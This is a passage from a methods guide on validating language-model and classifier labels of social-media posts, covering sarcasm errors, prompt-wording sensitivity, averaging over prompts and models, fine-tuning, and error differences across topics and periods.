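A post can praise one thing and attack another, which makes a single sentiment label ambiguous. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis and Hesitancy Analysis*, Annan, Eiden and colleagues (2025) prompted four models from 2024 or earlier to label posts about vaccines. In one example, the writer trusts the measles vaccine, calls the COVID-19 vaccine ineffective and tells someone to stop spreading fear. The correct label was positive because the task was about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet chose positive, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose negative.

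In a study of COVID-19 vaccines, the correct label for the same post would have been negative. The codebook and the prompt therefore need to specify the target, and a post that mentions two targets needs two labels, as in Ayesh and colleagues' pairs of posts and targets. This requires more labelling, but coders don't have to decide which of two attitudes matters more.

Classifiers make a related mistake when a post supports something by criticising its opponents. Daniulaityte and colleagues' classifier labelled a tweet that called a governor "very ignorant to not see the value of cannabis" as negative, though the coders considered it positive about cannabis. Annan and colleagues give four further examples in which people support vaccination by attacking or worrying about those who refuse it. Of their five sentiment examples, GPT-4 labelled four correctly, Claude 3 Sonnet two, and GPT-3.5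 and Llama 2 none. The correct label was always positive, so each mistake would have made the public look less supportive of vaccines than it was.

Annan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate difficult posts, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen. The team also invented the wording to protect users' privacy, and their notes on the measles example quote a phrase, "fear-mongering crap", that doesn't appear in the printed post. The model presumably made its predictions on the original posts, so other researchers can't check them by running a newer model on the printed versions.

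### What the author meant and what readers understood

A sarcastic post means something other than what it literally says. In one example from Annan and colleagues, a post urges people to announce that they are skipping the polio vaccine and adds that "a few thousand dead kids is just the cost of freedom." Taken literally, the post opposes vaccination, but most readers would understand it as an attack on people who refuse vaccines, because hardly anyone would say it sincerely. GPT-4 labelled it positive, and the other three models labelled it negative.

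Readers have a harder time recognizing sarcasm when the literal meaning is believable. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) includes a tweet that thanks someone for being "so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings". The tweet's author explained that a writer had berated them at a book signing, which nobody could know from the tweet.

Oprea and Magdy distinguish intended sarcasm, which the author meant, from perceived sarcasm, which readers see in the post. To measure the difference, they asked Twitter users to each submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own, explain why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrite it to say the same thing directly. After quality checks, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained.

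Three outside annotators then labelled part of the collection, and Oprea and Magdy compared the majority's answer with the author's:

| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| **Author: sarcastic** | 61 | 26 |
| **Author: not sarcastic** | 50 | 322 |

In Oprea and Magdy's study, readers missed 30 percent of the intended sarcasm, and 45 percent of the tweets they considered sarcastic weren't meant that way. Their F1 against the tweet writers' own labels was 0.62. They also disagreed with one another, with pairwise kappas between 0.36 and 0.39, even though the researchers had chosen annotators of the same gender and from the same country to reduce cultural differences.

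Researchers who want to know what people think of a policy need the intended meaning of a post, but the perceived meaning may matter more to those studying how a hateful post affects its audience. Outside coders can label only the sarcasm they perceive, so a classifier trained on their labels learns to predict how readers like them would interpret a post.

Some researchers rely on marks that authors add themselves, such as "#sarcasm" on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit, instead of outside coders. This provides many labels, but the marked posts may be unusual. Oprea and Magdy re-examined an older dataset whose annotators had read tweets with the hashtags removed. The annotators had labelled 58 percent of the tweets that originally had a sarcasm hashtag as not sarcastic. People may add a hashtag because readers would otherwise miss the sarcasm, or they may be talking about sarcasm rather than using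 it. None of the tweets that users submitted for *iSarcasm* had such a hashtag.

Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, compared 33 human raters, mostly academics, with eight set-ups of models available in August 2024. Both groups rated sentences on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha within each group was 0.95 for sentiment and 0.25 for sarcasm.

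This low agreement is partly due to the test, which had only 25 sarcasm sentences. Some of them, such as "You've really outdone yourself this time," can naturally be read in two ways without context. People's sarcasm ratings also varied less than their sentiment ratings (a standard deviation of 1.07 compared with 1.60), which lowers alpha for the same amount of disagreement. Bojić and colleagues found no significant difference between the average sarcasm ratings of people and models, but two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about every sentence.

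### How classifiers get sarcasm wrong

Fine-tuned encoders and prompted models seem to make opposite mistakes on sarcastic posts. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tests this with Turkish posts sorted by whether they are hateful and whether they are sarcastic. Four fine-tuned encoder set-ups had average F1 scores between 0.74 and 0.83 on the non-sarcastic posts. All four did worse on the sarcastic posts, mainly because they missed hateful ones. GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, prompted without examples, found 82 and 76 percent of the hateful sarcastic posts but tended to flag harmless sarcasm as hateful. In a community that uses a lot of sarcasm, encoders like these would probably undercount hate, while these prompted models could overcount it.

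Models that label sarcasm itself also produce many false alarms when researchers only prompt them. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, used political comments from Reddit, half of which their authors had marked with "/s". Each model saw the comment and the thread before it. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 had an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 of 0.75. When half the posts are true cases, recall follows from those two figures:

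recall = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1) = 0.75 × 0.30 / 0.25 = 0.90

GPT-4's accuracy of 0.70 then means that it also flagged about half of the comments that had no sarcasm mark. After fine-tuning on about 10,000 comments from the same collection, Llama 2 13B had an accuracy of 0.83, the same as the average of five human labellers.

Such a score doesn't show that the model worked out what each author meant. In earlier research on the same comments, a simple model that used pairs of neighbouring words had an accuracy of 0.77, higher than GPT-4's. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) reports a similar result for irony in tweets, with an F1 of 0.69 for a fine-tuned multilingual encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, and 0.66 for a model that used only weighted word counts. Much of a classifier's score may therefore come from phrases common in sarcastic posts, and the score could fall on a topic or in a community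 where people use other phrases.

One such difference is that Nigerians may signal sarcasm by switching from Standard English into Pidgin, as *The Register Gap* (2026) describes. A classifier trained on American tweets could not have learned this signal, and an American coder might also miss it.

Alkaoud (2025), in *On the effectiveness of limited-data large language model fine-tuning for Arabic*, sorted a random sample of a fine-tuned GPT-4o mini's mistakes on Arabic tweets by cause. Two kinds were mostly missed sarcasm. The model took absurd exaggerations literally, such as comparisons between a minor digital annoyance and a major world event, and it missed criticism phrased as a compliment or helpful advice. In the third kind, the model labelled sincere complaints, jokes or strong emotion as sarcastic. Alkaoud doesn't give counts, but the division is useful because making the model more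 sensitive to exaggeration could also increase its false alarms on angry posts.

Distinguishing types of sarcasm is harder still. In *Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), four annotators sorted sarcastic lines from television comedies and other shows into seven types, including polite, raging and deadpan (delivered in a flat tone). Models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 often chose "deadpan" when the correct answer was another type or no sarcasm at all. The mistake is understandable because a transcript doesn't convey a flat tone. The models also labelled friendly teasing as hostile sarcasm. In one scene, a character jokes about a lane full of liars and calls a friend a "big liar". Every model chose "obnoxious sarcasm", although the annotators found no sarcasm.

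### What the remedies achieve

The cheapest remedy is to add instructions about sarcasm to the prompt. Gao and colleagues tried a prompt in which the model first named the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the line, and then looked for a mismatch. They compared it with an ordinary prompt for step-by-step reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shares of lines classified correctly were:

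| | Step-by-step prompt | Emotion prompt | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | 6% | 9% | 39% |
| Deadpan | 33% | 50% | 55% |
| Polite | 10% | 33% | 57% |
| Manic | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Obnoxious | 25% | 39% | 67% |
| Raging | 25% | 42% | 71% |
| Self-deprecating | 26% | 35% | 87% |
| Not sarcastic | 91% | 66% | 95% |

The emotion prompt improved detection of six of the seven types of sarcasm, but it also made the model label many more ordinary lines as sarcastic. Overall accuracy fell from 57 to 52 percent. The loss would be worse on ordinary social-media posts, most of which aren't sarcastic. A team that adds such an instruction should check it on sincere posts as well as sarcastic ones.

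Findings conflict on whether prompting for step-by-step reasoning improves sarcasm detection. According to the review in *The Register Gap*, one benchmark found that it can make detection worse, while in *Sarc7* it raised the accuracy of all five models above that of a plain prompt. The same review reports gains of up to 9.87 percent in macro F1 from adding relevant retrieved information to the prompt, though typical gains are probably smaller.

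Adding labelled examples to the prompt doesn't reliably help either. Majumder and Sen (2026), in *Small Wins Big*, tested four open models on headlines that mixed Hindi and English. Half the headlines were sarcastic, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Examples raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 50 to 62 percent, but Mistral and Gemma 3 got slightly worse and Phi-4 stayed at 60 percent. Annan and colleagues found no significant gain from examples when GPT-4 labelled sentiment about vaccines, though they didn't score sarcastic posts separately.

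Fine-tuning on more labelled posts has a larger measured effect. Alkaoud's GPT-4o mini had an F1 for sarcasm of 0.353 after training on 100 Arabic tweets and 0.578 after training on 500. The 500-tweet version averaged 0.571 over five runs, but Alkaoud tested the 100-tweet version only once. Each version also used a validation set as large as its training set, so the two versions required 200 and 1,000 labelled tweets in total. The same increase in training data raised the macro F1 for sentiment only from 0.778 to 0.781. Sarcasm may have benefited much more because a random 100 tweets probably included few sarcastic ones.

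The gain also depended on the model. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, averaged 0.473 after training on 500 tweets, below the 0.504 that GPT-4 had scored in earlier research with three examples in the prompt. Even a classifier that scored 0.578 would miss about four in ten sarcastic tweets if its precision and recall were equal.

Majumder and Sen's fine-tuned DistilBERT had an accuracy of 84 percent, far above the prompted models, but their data may exaggerate the benefit of fine-tuning. They used headlines from an existing dataset that combines *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, with *HuffPost*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro translated them. A classifier could do well by learning the style of each publication, which wouldn't help it detect sarcasm in ordinary users' posts.

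Coders and classifiers might also do better with the surrounding conversation. Zhang and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which adding the previous message helped classifiers detect sarcasm on Twitter but not on Reddit, where they did best with the reply alone. Because extra text can also make a classifier less accurate, a team should compare scores with and without the thread on its own test set.

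In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) show how coders can use context without reading entire discussions. They split Reddit threads into chains of replies, ideally five comments long, and had native speakers of six languages judge each comment with the original post and its chain in view. A classifier that sees only the comment will make some mistakes because it lacks information the coders had. Green and colleagues couldn't test this because their data didn't include the comments that people were answering.

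Another option is to train a separate sarcasm classifier and handle the posts it flags separately. This looks promising on balanced test sets, where Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT had an F1 of 0.917, but sarcasm is usually much rarer in practice. Suppose a classifier as accurate as Gole and Miranskyy's Llama 2 finds 83 percent of sarcastic comments and wrongly flags 17 percent of the others. If 2 percent of comments are sarcastic, only about 9 percent of the flagged comments will be. A team that reversed the sentiment label of every flagged comment would introduce about ten mistakes for each one it corrected. Using the flags to choose posts for people to read would be much safer.

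Human review helps only if reviewers can tell what the author meant, and the readers in *iSarcasm* often couldn't. Reviewers probably need to see the thread, and they need an option to mark a post as unclear, so that the study can report how many posts it can't classify with confidence.

Reviewers need some posts on which the models agree, as well as those on which they disagree. Selecting only the posts where models disagree would have missed 23 hateful sarcastic posts in *SarcasTraps*. Four encoder set-ups were each trained five times from different random starts, and all 20 resulting models labelled these posts as not hateful.

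The prompted models in these tests, including GPT-4.1 in *SarcasTraps*, are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may handle sarcasm better. A team using a newer model can test it on a few hundred hateful and harmless posts, with sarcastic and sincere examples of each. It can then report recall on the hateful posts and false alarms on the harmless ones, separately for sarcastic and sincere posts.

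## Alternative prompts and repeated runs

When Gao and colleagues told models to look for a mismatch of emotions, one model found more sarcasm but also labelled many more sincere lines as sarcastic. Only the wording of the prompt had changed. Prompt wording can affect measurements, much as the phrasing of a survey question can. Researchers can test how much their results depend on the prompt by labelling the same posts several times with different prompts.

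### How wording changes a label

A generative model receives the instructions and the post as one sequence of tokens and gives each possible next token a score. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" depends on *d*, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no":

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Near zero, the model almost always gives the higher-scoring answer.

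Suppose *d*, the log-odds of "yes" over "no", is 0.4 for an ambiguous post. The model outputs "yes" 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost always at a temperature near zero. If a new wording lowers *d* by 0.6, the model outputs "yes" 45 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never near zero. The same change barely affects a clear post, where *d* might fall from 4 to 3.4 and the probability of "yes" from 98 to 97 percent. Wording therefore matters most for constructs with many borderline posts.

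A team that prompts a model has to choose the instructions, the order of the labels, any examples, the output format, the temperature and the model version. Fine-tuning also requires choosing the sample of training posts and the random seed, which sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the training posts. The prompt used for labelling may also differ from the one used in training.

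In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices by repeatedly asking models which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Rearranging the clauses of the question moved the answers by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms moved them by only about 3. Telling the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the company's founder moved them by 85 points, though that arguably asks a different question. All these figures come from a single pair of plans, so they don't measure how many labels would change in a large collection.

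Even the names of the answer options can matter. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' answers.

### Fifty versions of one codebook

In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tested more than a thousand prompts on three constructs. The first was gratitude in Reddit posts. The other two were positive meaning making (describing a good change that came out of a bad event) and negative core beliefs (sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world), both in reflective essays by young women.

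For each construct, they wrote several versions of each part of the codebook, including the definition, the task and the rules for difficult cases. A program then combined these parts at random into 50 prompts. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, and Llama 3.3 labelled about 250 texts with every prompt. The team picked the best and worst prompts by F1 and scored them on a similar number of new texts. They also tried 50 sets of four to ten labelled examples with each of these prompts and kept the best set. The F1 scores on the new texts were:

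| | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Worst prompt with examples | Best prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude, GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Gratitude, Llama 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Meaning making, GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Meaning making, Llama 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Negative core beliefs, GPT-5.4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Negative core beliefs, Llama 3.3 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

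The gap between the best and worst wording ranged from 0.06 to 0.28, although every prompt was a reasonable reading of the same codebook. Good examples made up for much of the loss from a bad prompt, but many sets of examples lowered the score. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the examples could also lower it. With the worst prompt for negative core beliefs, adding reasoning cut GPT-5.4's F1 from 0.81 to 0.45.

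These gaps are between extremes. The best prompt was significantly better than the median one in only two of the six cases, partly because the samples were small; only 65 of the new texts expressed negative core beliefs.

The wording also changed which kind of error was more common. Of the 71 codebook parts that Anglin and colleagues tested, only three raised both precision and recall, each by just 0.01. Most raised one and lowered the other by a similar amount. For example, one rule excluded negative remarks about particular people from core beliefs. Prompts with this rule had, on average, 0.13 lower recall and 0.11 higher precision. For a prompt with recall of 0.85 and precision of 0.75, such a change would leave F1 at about 0.79 but reduce the number of texts flagged per 100 true cases from 113 to 84.

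### Four prompts for the same comments

Green and colleagues used four prompts to sort their 560 comments into seven ways of objecting to another user. The first gave GPT-4 the names of the tactics with examples, and the second gave definitions with examples. The third was like the first but allowed the answer "No Match". The fourth asked a separate yes-or-no question about each tactic, with a definition and no examples. GPT-4's F1 scores were:

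| | Names and examples | Definitions and examples | "No Match" allowed | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral corruption | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Logical disqualification | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Physical threat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Ad hominem | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Content threat | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Self-control | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
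| Space control | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.83, and both extremes came from the same prompt. No prompt was best for every tactic. The first three prompts allowed only one tactic per comment, so their answers could have matched at most 560 of the 647 labels.

The prompt greatly changed how often GPT-4 used the content threat label, which the scores for that label don't show. The coders found 87 content threats. GPT-4 flagged about 11 comments when given definitions and examples, and about 372 when asked separate questions. Depending on the prompt, a researcher relying on GPT-4's counts would have concluded that content threats were rare or that they made up two thirds of the comments.

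The best prompt for one model version may also fail on the next. On the separate questions, GPT-4o had an F1 below 0.08 for three tactics and identified no cases of two others, yet on the other prompts it often did as well as GPT-4 or better. Green and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's additional training may have made it less suited to the task. A fault in the code that read its answers could also have produced the low scores.

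### The moral-foundations reversal

According to moral foundations theory, people base moral judgements on a few basic concerns, such as care for others, loyalty and respect for authority. In *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 16,123 Reddit comments that people had coded for these foundations. For each foundation, they gave GPT-4 a definition and asked a separate yes-or-no question.

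*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) compares this result with later ones. When asked about each foundation separately, GPT-4 found only about 15 percent of the comments that coders had marked as authority. When Bulla and colleagues (2025) asked it to choose from all the foundations at once, its precision for authority was between 0.13 and 0.19, or four to seven false alarms for every correct label. Pita concludes that GPT-4 had gone from using the label far too rarely to using it far too often. Results for care, the foundation that models code best, stayed stable when the prompts changed.

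The two results come from different teams, so differences in data or coders may explain part of the change. Pita also gives an example that avoids this problem by using a single set of posts. In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT label the moral language in 2,983 social-media posts. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT used the authority label 96 percent more often than people did. With examples, it used the label 38 percent less often than people did.

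The same happened with moral language in general. Without examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's odds of calling a post moral were about 13 times those of the human raters. With examples, its odds of calling a post non-moral were nearly twice theirs. Its average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.32, but it now badly undercounted moral posts instead of overcounting them.

Pita argues that an instrument whose errors change direction with the wording isn't measuring the intended construct. A weaker explanation is that GPT-4 may barely be able to tell authority from other topics, so most comments lie near its boundary between "yes" and "no" and a small change in wording moves many of them across. Either way, the counts are unusable. The care labels were stable but not necessarily accurate, since GPT-4's F1 for care was only 0.53 in Rathje and colleagues' test.

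Asking GPT-4 separate questions made it undercount authority but overcount content threats, so researchers can't predict the direction of the error from the prompt format. They have to test both formats on their own posts.

### Repeating the same prompt

Repeated runs test only whether a model gives the same answers to the same prompt, which it usually does. Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, on tweets in eight African languages, and the weighted kappa between the runs was between 0.93 and 0.99. Agreement with human labels was much lower. In Tsonga, the kappa between runs was 0.93, but the F1 against human labels was 0.45.

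Small differences remain even at a temperature of zero because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run. When Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same question about business plans 100 times, its probability of choosing the first plan ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. At a temperature of zero, all of those runs would give the same answer, but a post whose probability varied around 0.5 would get different labels in different runs. Higher temperatures add more variation. In a small check on 70 texts, Anglin and colleagues found that raising the temperature consistently reduced reliability but did not consistently improve performance.

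Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, show how little a stable answer proves. They had Qwen3.5, an open model, score 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on artificial intelligence. It rated each one five times for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between documents:

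ICC = V(documents) / [V(documents) + V(runs)]

The intraclass correlations were between 0.994 and 0.996, so differences between runs accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation. Yet the scores barely correlated with the same respondents' survey answers on the same subjects. The model was prompted to judge whether a text talked about safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. A high intraclass correlation rules out only random variation between runs, because all five runs put the same question to the same model and so repeated any mismatch between the question and the construct.

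A change of model version is harder to notice than random variation because the labels may all shift in the same direction. On English tweets, Rathje and colleagues measured an F1 for sentiment of 0.69 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.62 with the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which was more likely to label neutral tweets as positive or negative. Researchers who changed models halfway through a study could mistake this for a rise in emotional language. They can guard against this by recording the exact version and relabelling a fixed set of posts whenever the model changes.

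### A procedure for testing alternatives

A team can test its prompts in four steps:

1. Before labelling any posts, write several versions of the prompt that all express the codebook. Decide which label orders, example sets and models to try, and which score will determine the choice.
2. Compare the versions on development posts and choose the main one.
3. Label the same test posts with the main version and the other acceptable ones. Report the range of precision, recall and F1, the share of posts each version flags, and the share of posts whose label changes.
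4. Label the full collection, or a large random sample of it, with each of those versions and rerun the study's main analysis every time.

Choosing the alternative prompts in advance also keeps a team from trying prompts until one produces the finding it hoped for. Testing every version on the same posts ensures that differences in the scores come from the versions and not from the sample.

Anglin and colleagues, like Bunt and colleagues, used a separate test set to guard against a prompt that won by luck. Their winning combinations scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.91 on the development data for gratitude, meaning making and negative core beliefs, and 0.92, 0.85 and 0.85 on the final test data. The drops are within the margin of error, but scores would be expected to fall after selecting the best combinations on the development data.

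In step 3, the acceptable versions shouldn't include any that did badly on the development posts. A result is fragile if it changes between two prompts that both had an F1 of 0.83, but not necessarily if it changes under a prompt with an F1 of 0.55. A team should report a fragile result as uncertain even if the team's preferred prompt gives a clear answer.

Better prompts can reduce the spread. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of it to prompts that leave the task unclear. In its tests, adding labelled examples reduced prompt sensitivity most consistently, while fuller instructions often helped but didn't remove it.

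### Averaging over prompts and models

A team can combine the answers from several prompts instead of relying on one. Camuffo and colleagues published a protocol in January 2026 that sets the number of prompt rewordings (*P*), repeated draws for each rewording (*S*) and models from different families (*M*). For a single label per text, they recommend three to five rewordings, 20 draws and two models. Their minimum is three rewordings, ten draws and one model.

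If errors from the three sources are independent, the variance of an average score is roughly:

V = V(model) / M + V(prompt) / P + V(run) / (M × P × S)

Suppose the variance is 4 between models, 4 between prompts and 1 between runs. A single answer then has a variance of 9. Averaging 20 answers from one model to the same prompt reduces this only to 8.05. Averaging 20 answers from two models, each given the same five prompts twice, reduces it to 2.85. When runs already agree, repeating a prompt reduces the variance very little.

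The protocol also combines answers in a set order, taking a majority vote over the draws for each prompt, then over the prompts for each model, and then over the models. The order can change the label. Suppose ten draws for each of three prompts produce 10, 4 and 4 votes for "hostile". Pooling all 30 draws gives 18 votes and the label "hostile", but voting prompt by prompt gives "not hostile", two to one. Camuffo and colleagues therefore tell researchers to choose the rule in advance. When agreement between models is poor (kappa below 0.6), they recommend a statistical method such as Dawid–Skene, which estimates each model's error rates along with the true labels.

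Under the protocol, researchers also ask one question at a time, randomise the order of the options and let the model answer "cannot judge". They report agreement between prompts and between models, with confidence intervals. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using models when experts' disagreement about a construct is meaningful in itself, which may rule them out for some studies of offensiveness.

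With five rewordings, 20 draws and two models, the full protocol needs 200 calls per post, or about 74 million for the 371,000 tweets in the vaccine study. To reduce the cost, a team could run the full protocol only on its test posts and a random sample, then label the rest with fewer prompts.

Averaging can't remove a mistake that every prompt and model makes. The standard Dawid–Skene method assumes that models' errors are independent given the true label, so it would treat a shared misreading of an idiom as strong evidence for the wrong label. Including bad prompts can also make the average worse, which is a reason to select prompts on development data first. Camuffo and colleagues demonstrated the variation mainly on business texts. They cite earlier work in which combining models, prompts and roles brought evaluations of business plans closer to those of experts, but this still needs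 to be tested on social-media posts.

### Whether fine-tuning makes wording matter less

An encoder such as BERT usually receives no instructions, so the team has no prompt to vary, but a fine-tuned generative model still takes one. There is little direct evidence on how much fine-tuning reduces the model's sensitivity to the prompt's wording, and the closest test concerns search engines.

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 10,000 examples to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Each model trained with one fixed instruction. Choi then tested it on ten rewordings it hadn't seen, repeated the training with three random seeds, and measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ranking score across the ten rewordings:

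| Model size (weights) | Before training | Trained with short instruction | Trained with detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Training cut the sensitivity of the two smaller models by 54 to 71 percent. The largest model was already fairly stable, and neither training instruction changed its sensitivity by a statistically significant amount. However, it was reliably more stable after training with the short instruction than with the other one. A Gemma model of similar size showed the same tendency less clearly, and a Mistral model didn't show it.

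In a second experiment by Choi, fine-tuning helped less when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. The 8-billion-weight model learned to judge whether a product matched a shopping search, and this time the ten test instructions included the one used in training. The model trained on the first instruction became 5.5 points more accurate with that instruction but only 1.1 points more accurate on average with the other nine. For the model trained on the tenth instruction, the gains were 3.1 and 1.2 points. A team that fine-tunes with one prompt and then tidies up the wording before labelling its collection could lose most of the benefit.

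Fine-tuning seemed to increase the model's sensitivity when Choi let it write its answer freely. The increase largely disappeared when Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed labels, although average accuracy was almost the same.

None of these tests involved a construct like hostility or vaccine intent. Choi's seeds also changed only the starting weights and the order of the examples, so they don't show the effect of training on a different sample of posts. The choice of sample can matter more than the seed, especially when the sample is small, and may explain part of the spread in RoBERTa's scores across the five splits in Lee and colleagues' Reddit study.

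A team with a fine-tuned classifier can test this directly by retraining it on several random samples of its labelled posts, with several seeds for each sample, and scoring every version on the same test posts. The team can then run the main analysis with each version's labels, as it would for alternative prompts.

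## Subsamples by topic, period, platform and author

A classifier may label some kinds of posts better than others. For example, it may find most hostile posts about one topic but miss most of those about another. A single score from a random test set averages the two results, which hides the difference.

### What an average hides

Overall recall is the average of the recall in each subset, weighted by that subset's share of the true cases:

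recall = sum over subsets of (share of true cases × recall in subset)

Suppose a team measures hostility in posts about immigration and farm subsidies. Immigration accounts for 90 percent of the hostile posts, and the classifier finds 80 percent of those but only 40 percent of the hostile posts about subsidies. Its overall recall of 0.76 looks respectable, but even without false positives, the measured ratio of hostile subsidy posts to hostile immigration posts would be half the true ratio.

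Methodologists call this differential error, meaning that the error rate differs between the groups, periods or conditions a study compares. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that a model's errors can vary with topic, linguistic style and demographic group, and that errors can bias a study's estimates even when accuracy and agreement are high.

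Precision depends on how common the construct is in each subset, so a team should also compare recall and the false-alarm rate, the share of posts without the construct that the classifier wrongly flags.

### How many true cases each subset needs

The team first lists the comparisons its study will make, such as before and after an event. It then labels enough posts in each subset to calculate precision and recall separately, with confidence intervals. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between two recalls, r1 and r2, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each subset needs about this many true cases:

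n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r1(1 − r1) + r2(1 − r2)] / (r1 − r2)²

Detecting a difference between a recall of 0.80 in one subset and 0.70 in another takes about 290 true cases in each. Detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.80 takes about 200. If 10 percent of posts express the construct, coders would have to read about 2,900 random posts per subset to find 290 true cases, and if 1 percent do, about 29,000.

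Most teams will have far fewer cases. With 50 in each subset, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. If the classifier found 40 of 50 cases in one subset and 35 of 50 in the other, the 95 percent interval for the gap would run from −7 to 27 points. Reporting this as "no significant difference" would be misleading, because the classifier could easily be much worse in the second subset. Enriched samples reduce the number of posts annotators must read. Combining months into longer periods gives each subset more cases but makes the comparison coarser.

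When a construct is rare, small differences in the false-alarm rate also matter. Suppose 1 percent of posts in each of two subsets are true cases and recall is 0.75 in both, but the false-alarm rate is 0.5 percent in one and 1.5 percent in the other. The classifier would flag 1.2 percent of posts in the first subset and 2.2 percent in the second. Detecting that difference in false-alarm rates takes about 1,550 posts without the construct in each subset, but such posts are easy to find.

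### Holding out whole topics

Posts about the same event share names, slogans and jokes. If a team splits its labelled posts at random, the classifier can learn these from the training posts and recognise them in the test posts. The score then estimates how well the classifier will do on more posts about the same events. To estimate how it will do on a new topic, the team has to train on all topics but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each topic. Holding out whole months in the same way estimates how it will do in a new period. In Lee and colleagues' Reddit study, scores varied between the three false claims even though the training data covered all three.

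Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2026), in *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, trained and tested a populism classifier on campaign speeches rather than posts. Four political science students labelled about 15,000 sentences from 70 speeches that Donald Trump gave between June 2016 and January 2017. A sentence could be neutral, anti-elitist (5.5 percent) or people-centric, meaning that it appealed to "the people" (3.4 percent). The team split the speeches by date, training on 56 and testing on the other 14.

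On Trump's speeches, a fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.746. The best prompted models in the first comparison, Qwen3 14B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.58 and 0.57. A later test used about 1,800 sentences from speeches by five European politicians, including Marine Le Pen and Alexis Tsipras, in the original languages and in English translation. RoBERTa's score dropped by about 24 points. The two prompted models, which also received the label frequencies from Trump's speeches, did about as well as they had on those speeches and beat RoBERTa by about ten points.

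The words that most influenced RoBERTa help explain the drop. For anti-elitism, they included "establishment", "rigged", "Washington" and "Hillary". Someone attacking the elite in Spain or Italy might say "la casta" instead. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because the test contained only about 100 anti-elitist and 60 people-centric sentences if populist sentences were as rare in the European speeches as in Trump's.

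The same problem could affect the study's main finding about Trump. Chalkidis and colleagues used RoBERTa to score 713 of Trump's speeches from 2015 to 2025 for populist intensity. The average was 1.67 in the 2016 primaries, 6.30 in the 2016 general election, 2.44 in the 2020 campaign and 1.50 in the 2024 campaign. The training speeches come from almost exactly the same months as the peak. Trump may have become less populist, but a classifier that had learned the vocabulary of 2016 would also give lower scores if he started using other words for the elite. Labelling a few thousand sentences from the 2020 and 2024 campaigns would help distinguish the two explanations.

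### Moving to another platform

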